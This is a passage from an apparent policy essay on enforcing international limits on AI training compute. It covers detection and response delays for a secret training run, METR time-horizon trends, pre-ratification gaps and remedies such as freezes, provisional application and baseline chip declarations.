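Inspectors take 30 days to notice that the site's power use does not match its records. They need another 21 days to examine more records, interview staff and conclude that a ministry ordered the work. By then it is day 51, and the run is about half complete. The other government spends 30 days consulting its allies, its companies and the joint commission before choosing to restrict trade in goods from the agreed list. Customs officials and exporters need 30 more days to put the restrictions into effect, so the restrictions start on day 111, after the run has finished on day 100.

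Some of these delays are optimistic. News of the 2026 Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office, even though OpenAI itself reported the breach.

Once a training run is complete, switching off the chips can no longer keep the model from existing. But the developer still has to refine the model and put it to use before it could provide an irreversible advantage.

### What one doubling is worth

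Data on AI progress give a rough idea of what a violator might gain in 111 days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR tests models on tasks, mostly in software, whose length it has measured or estimated, then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon should succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert ten hours, though it may need only minutes for each.

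In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days). The response in the example would arrive just after the violator's time horizon had doubled. This assumes that the violator's rival made no progress and that one secret project could match the pace of the whole industry, which probably overstates the violator's pace.

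One doubling is not in itself a decisive advantage. It is smaller than the uncertainty in some measurements of a single model. In a note for METR (2026), one of the method's developers cites an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range of more than three doublings. The developer adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. A better system needs help less often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take people longer to fix. A long horizon in software is also weak evidence of a long horizon in other work. In an earlier METR study, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required a model to use a computer visually.

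Models also do worse in ordinary work than on tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met Epoch's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks models can complete, based on METR's measure, with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The task length in OpenAI's internal data also grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

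If Naam is right, governments may have more time than the 3.6-month figure implies. But the rate of growth looks reliable on METR's own tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves were much less certain.

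Several doublings would be more worrying, especially if a lead in AI helped whoever held it build the next system faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was already happening at one company. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

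Research also depends on judgement, where AI is weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations in one test useful. But newer models had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work.

If a violator kept to the 3.6-month trend while its rival made no progress, its time horizon would be about twice as long as its rival's after 111 days and ten times as long after a year. If its own AI doubled the pace again, it would reach the tenfold lead in six months. Nobody knows what lead would be decisive, but a response that takes a year is much riskier than one that takes four months.

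### Which delay matters most

The test adds up the delays, so saving a day at any step shortens the total by one day. The table changes one assumption at a time in the 100-day run example. It assumes that the violator stops as soon as the response takes effect.

| Change | Total days | Doublings at 3.6 months | What happens to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 111 | 1.0 | Finishes 11 days before the response |
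| Detection takes 15 days | 96 | 0.9 | Stops at 96% |
| Detection takes 180 days | 261 | 2.4 | Finishes before anyone detects it |
| Attribution takes 90 days | 180 | 1.6 | Finishes during the investigation |
| Decision takes 180 days | 261 | 2.4 | Finishes while officials deliberate |
| Effect takes 120 days | 201 | 1.8 | Finishes before the restrictions take effect |
| Chips freeze 5 days after detection | 111 for the penalty | 0.3 before the freeze | Stops at 35% |

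Freezing the chips early helps far more than shortening other stages a little. Once the chips have stopped, officials can take longer over attribution and penalties without letting the run advance. Detection then matters most, because officials cannot freeze the chips until they detect the run.

Without a freeze, the other three steps take 81 days, so inspectors would have to detect a 100-day run by day 19. With a freeze that takes five days, they would have until day 95. Suppose they check the site every 30 days and have an independent 40% chance of noticing the run each time. The first check, on day 30, would come too late for the earlier deadline, but the three checks by day 90 would give them a 78% chance of meeting the later one.

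A government that had ordered the run might refuse to freeze it. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusing to cooperate as a procedural violation. The injured government would then not need to prove what the chips were doing. If the refusal came on day 35, and deciding on a response and carrying it out still took 30 days each, the response would take effect on day 95, shortly before the run finished. Choosing the response in advance could save several more weeks.

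Hardware that let outsiders switch off chips could shorten the last step to minutes. But a false alarm or a hostile official could then shut down a hospital's computers. Baker and colleagues advise caution with monitoring devices that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Getting the parties' approval would take time, but probably much less than trade restrictions would.

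Political decisions may be the slowest step, as they were with Iran. Negotiators can at least set deadlines for these decisions, but deadlines do not help detect a hidden training run.

### Between signing and entry into force

A limit can also take effect too late. Governments need time to ratify an agreement, write its procedures and hire inspectors, and each government can use that time to improve its position.

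In Park's data, 24 of the 50 civil-war agreements did not take effect on the day they were signed. A June 2008 agreement in Somalia allowed 30 days before fighting had to stop. Tajikistan's September 1994 ceasefire was to begin only once UN observers had deployed, which took 33 days.

Of the agreements that the parties later violated, 31% were breached between signing and entry into force. The total used for that percentage includes agreements that had no gap between the two. If violated agreements were as likely as the rest to have a gap, nearly two-thirds of the violated agreements with a gap were breached during it.

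Park suggests that parties may use this period to advance before the terms bind them. But the parties signed 35 of the 50 agreements while still at war, so some of the fighting may have been a continuation of that war. Park reports no comparison with the level of violence before signing, which would help to distinguish a last-minute push from fighting that was already under way.

The second Minsk agreement is a clearer case. The parties agreed on 12 February 2015 that a ceasefire would start on 15 February. Separatist and Russian forces kept attacking the rail junction of Debaltseve during those three days and captured it on 18 February.

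Nuclear testing is a closer precedent for AI. In August 1958 the United States said it was willing to suspend its tests from 31 October. It then carried out 37 tests in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October.

Developers would have similar reasons to hurry before a compute limit. If the gap lasted 180 days, a company with 29,000 H100s could finish one run of 10²⁶ calculations and get 80% of the way through another without breaking any rule. It might also begin a run much larger than the limit and ask permission to finish. A government whose chip quota depended on its stock at entry into force would want to buy as many chips as possible beforehand. Chinese internet companies rushed to order Nvidia chips in 2023 because they expected tighter American export controls.

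### Closing the gap

**An immediate freeze** would be the quickest remedy. On the day of signing, both governments would ban new runs above the limit and pause any already under way. Developers can save an unfinished run and resume it later, so the main cost would be idle equipment, about $1.4 million a day for 29,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour. Nobody could verify the freeze at first, but it would still be useful if inspectors arrived within, say, 60 days, because a secret 100-day run begun at signing would not yet have finished.

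**Provisional application**, which international law allows for all or part of a treaty, would let inspectors start before ratification. The United States and Russia provisionally applied parts of the New START nuclear treaty from its signing in April 2010, ten months before it entered into force. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, yet its monitoring stations detected North Korea's tests. But a government can usually end provisional application more easily than it can leave a treaty in force, and the US Senate might object to foreign inspectors arriving before it had voted.

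**Baseline declarations** would remove the reward for buying chips. Each government would declare the chips, sites and large runs it had on a date before the signing, and its quota would be based on what it had then. The Montreal Protocol used a similar rule. Governments signed it in 1987 but measured most of the first limits on ozone-damaging chemicals against 1986 levels, so a company could not earn a larger quota by producing more after the signing.

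Scher and Thiergart would establish a baseline chip count through self-reports and inspections, or by monitoring chip factories. A small error in that count could be serious. If a country declared 900,000 H100-equivalent chips but had 950,000, the undeclared 50,000 could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 59 days. Before relying on a declaration, inspectors would need to compare it with manufacturers' sales records.

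These measures deal with different problems, and a good agreement would use all three. If negotiators could get only one, the freeze would be the best choice, even if it went unverified for a few weeks, because inspectors can seal surplus chips later but cannot undo a training run.

### After a run is finished

Troops can leave a captured village while inspectors watch. Similarly, an owner can switch off its chips and inspectors can seal the racks. Both steps remove the violator's ability to continue, though neither undoes everything that happened before.

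A finished model is much harder to take back. One with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send it to another country in about 27 minutes. Even if a government deleted the model in front of inspectors, that would not prove it had kept no copy.

Knowledge is even harder to remove. After the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, Iran developed and installed more advanced centrifuges. A new deal could have put the machines in storage, but Iran's engineers would still have known how to build them. Similarly, AI developers would remember which methods had worked in a forbidden run.

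Deletion would be more believable if no one could have copied the model's weights elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre that inspectors monitor closely, mainly to track how people use the model. The security must be in place before anyone can copy the weights, so this approach suits declared runs far better than secret ones.

Limits on chips can still restrict what a violator does with its model. A single copy of the trillion-parameter model would fit in the memory of about 25 H100s, and inspectors would have little hope of finding so few. Using the model on a large scale would take many more. Assuming each group of 25 chips could do the work of 100 researchers, a project that needed the work of 100,000 researchers would require 25,000 chips, almost as many as the training run.

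The injured government might ask for equality instead. The violator could share the model with it, or the joint commission could let the injured government do one run of the same size. Either would restore the balance between the two countries, but both would then have a system they had agreed not to build. That might be tolerable if they had mainly feared each other's lead, but not if they had feared the technology itself.

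The violator's lead might also fade with time. If the computation needed to train a given model halves every eight months, rivals working under a fixed limit could match an illegal run of twice the limit after eight months. If the limit fell at the same rate, the violator would keep its lead for as long as everyone obeyed. The commission could pause the reductions for the injured government until it caught up, though this too would allow a second system of the forbidden kind.
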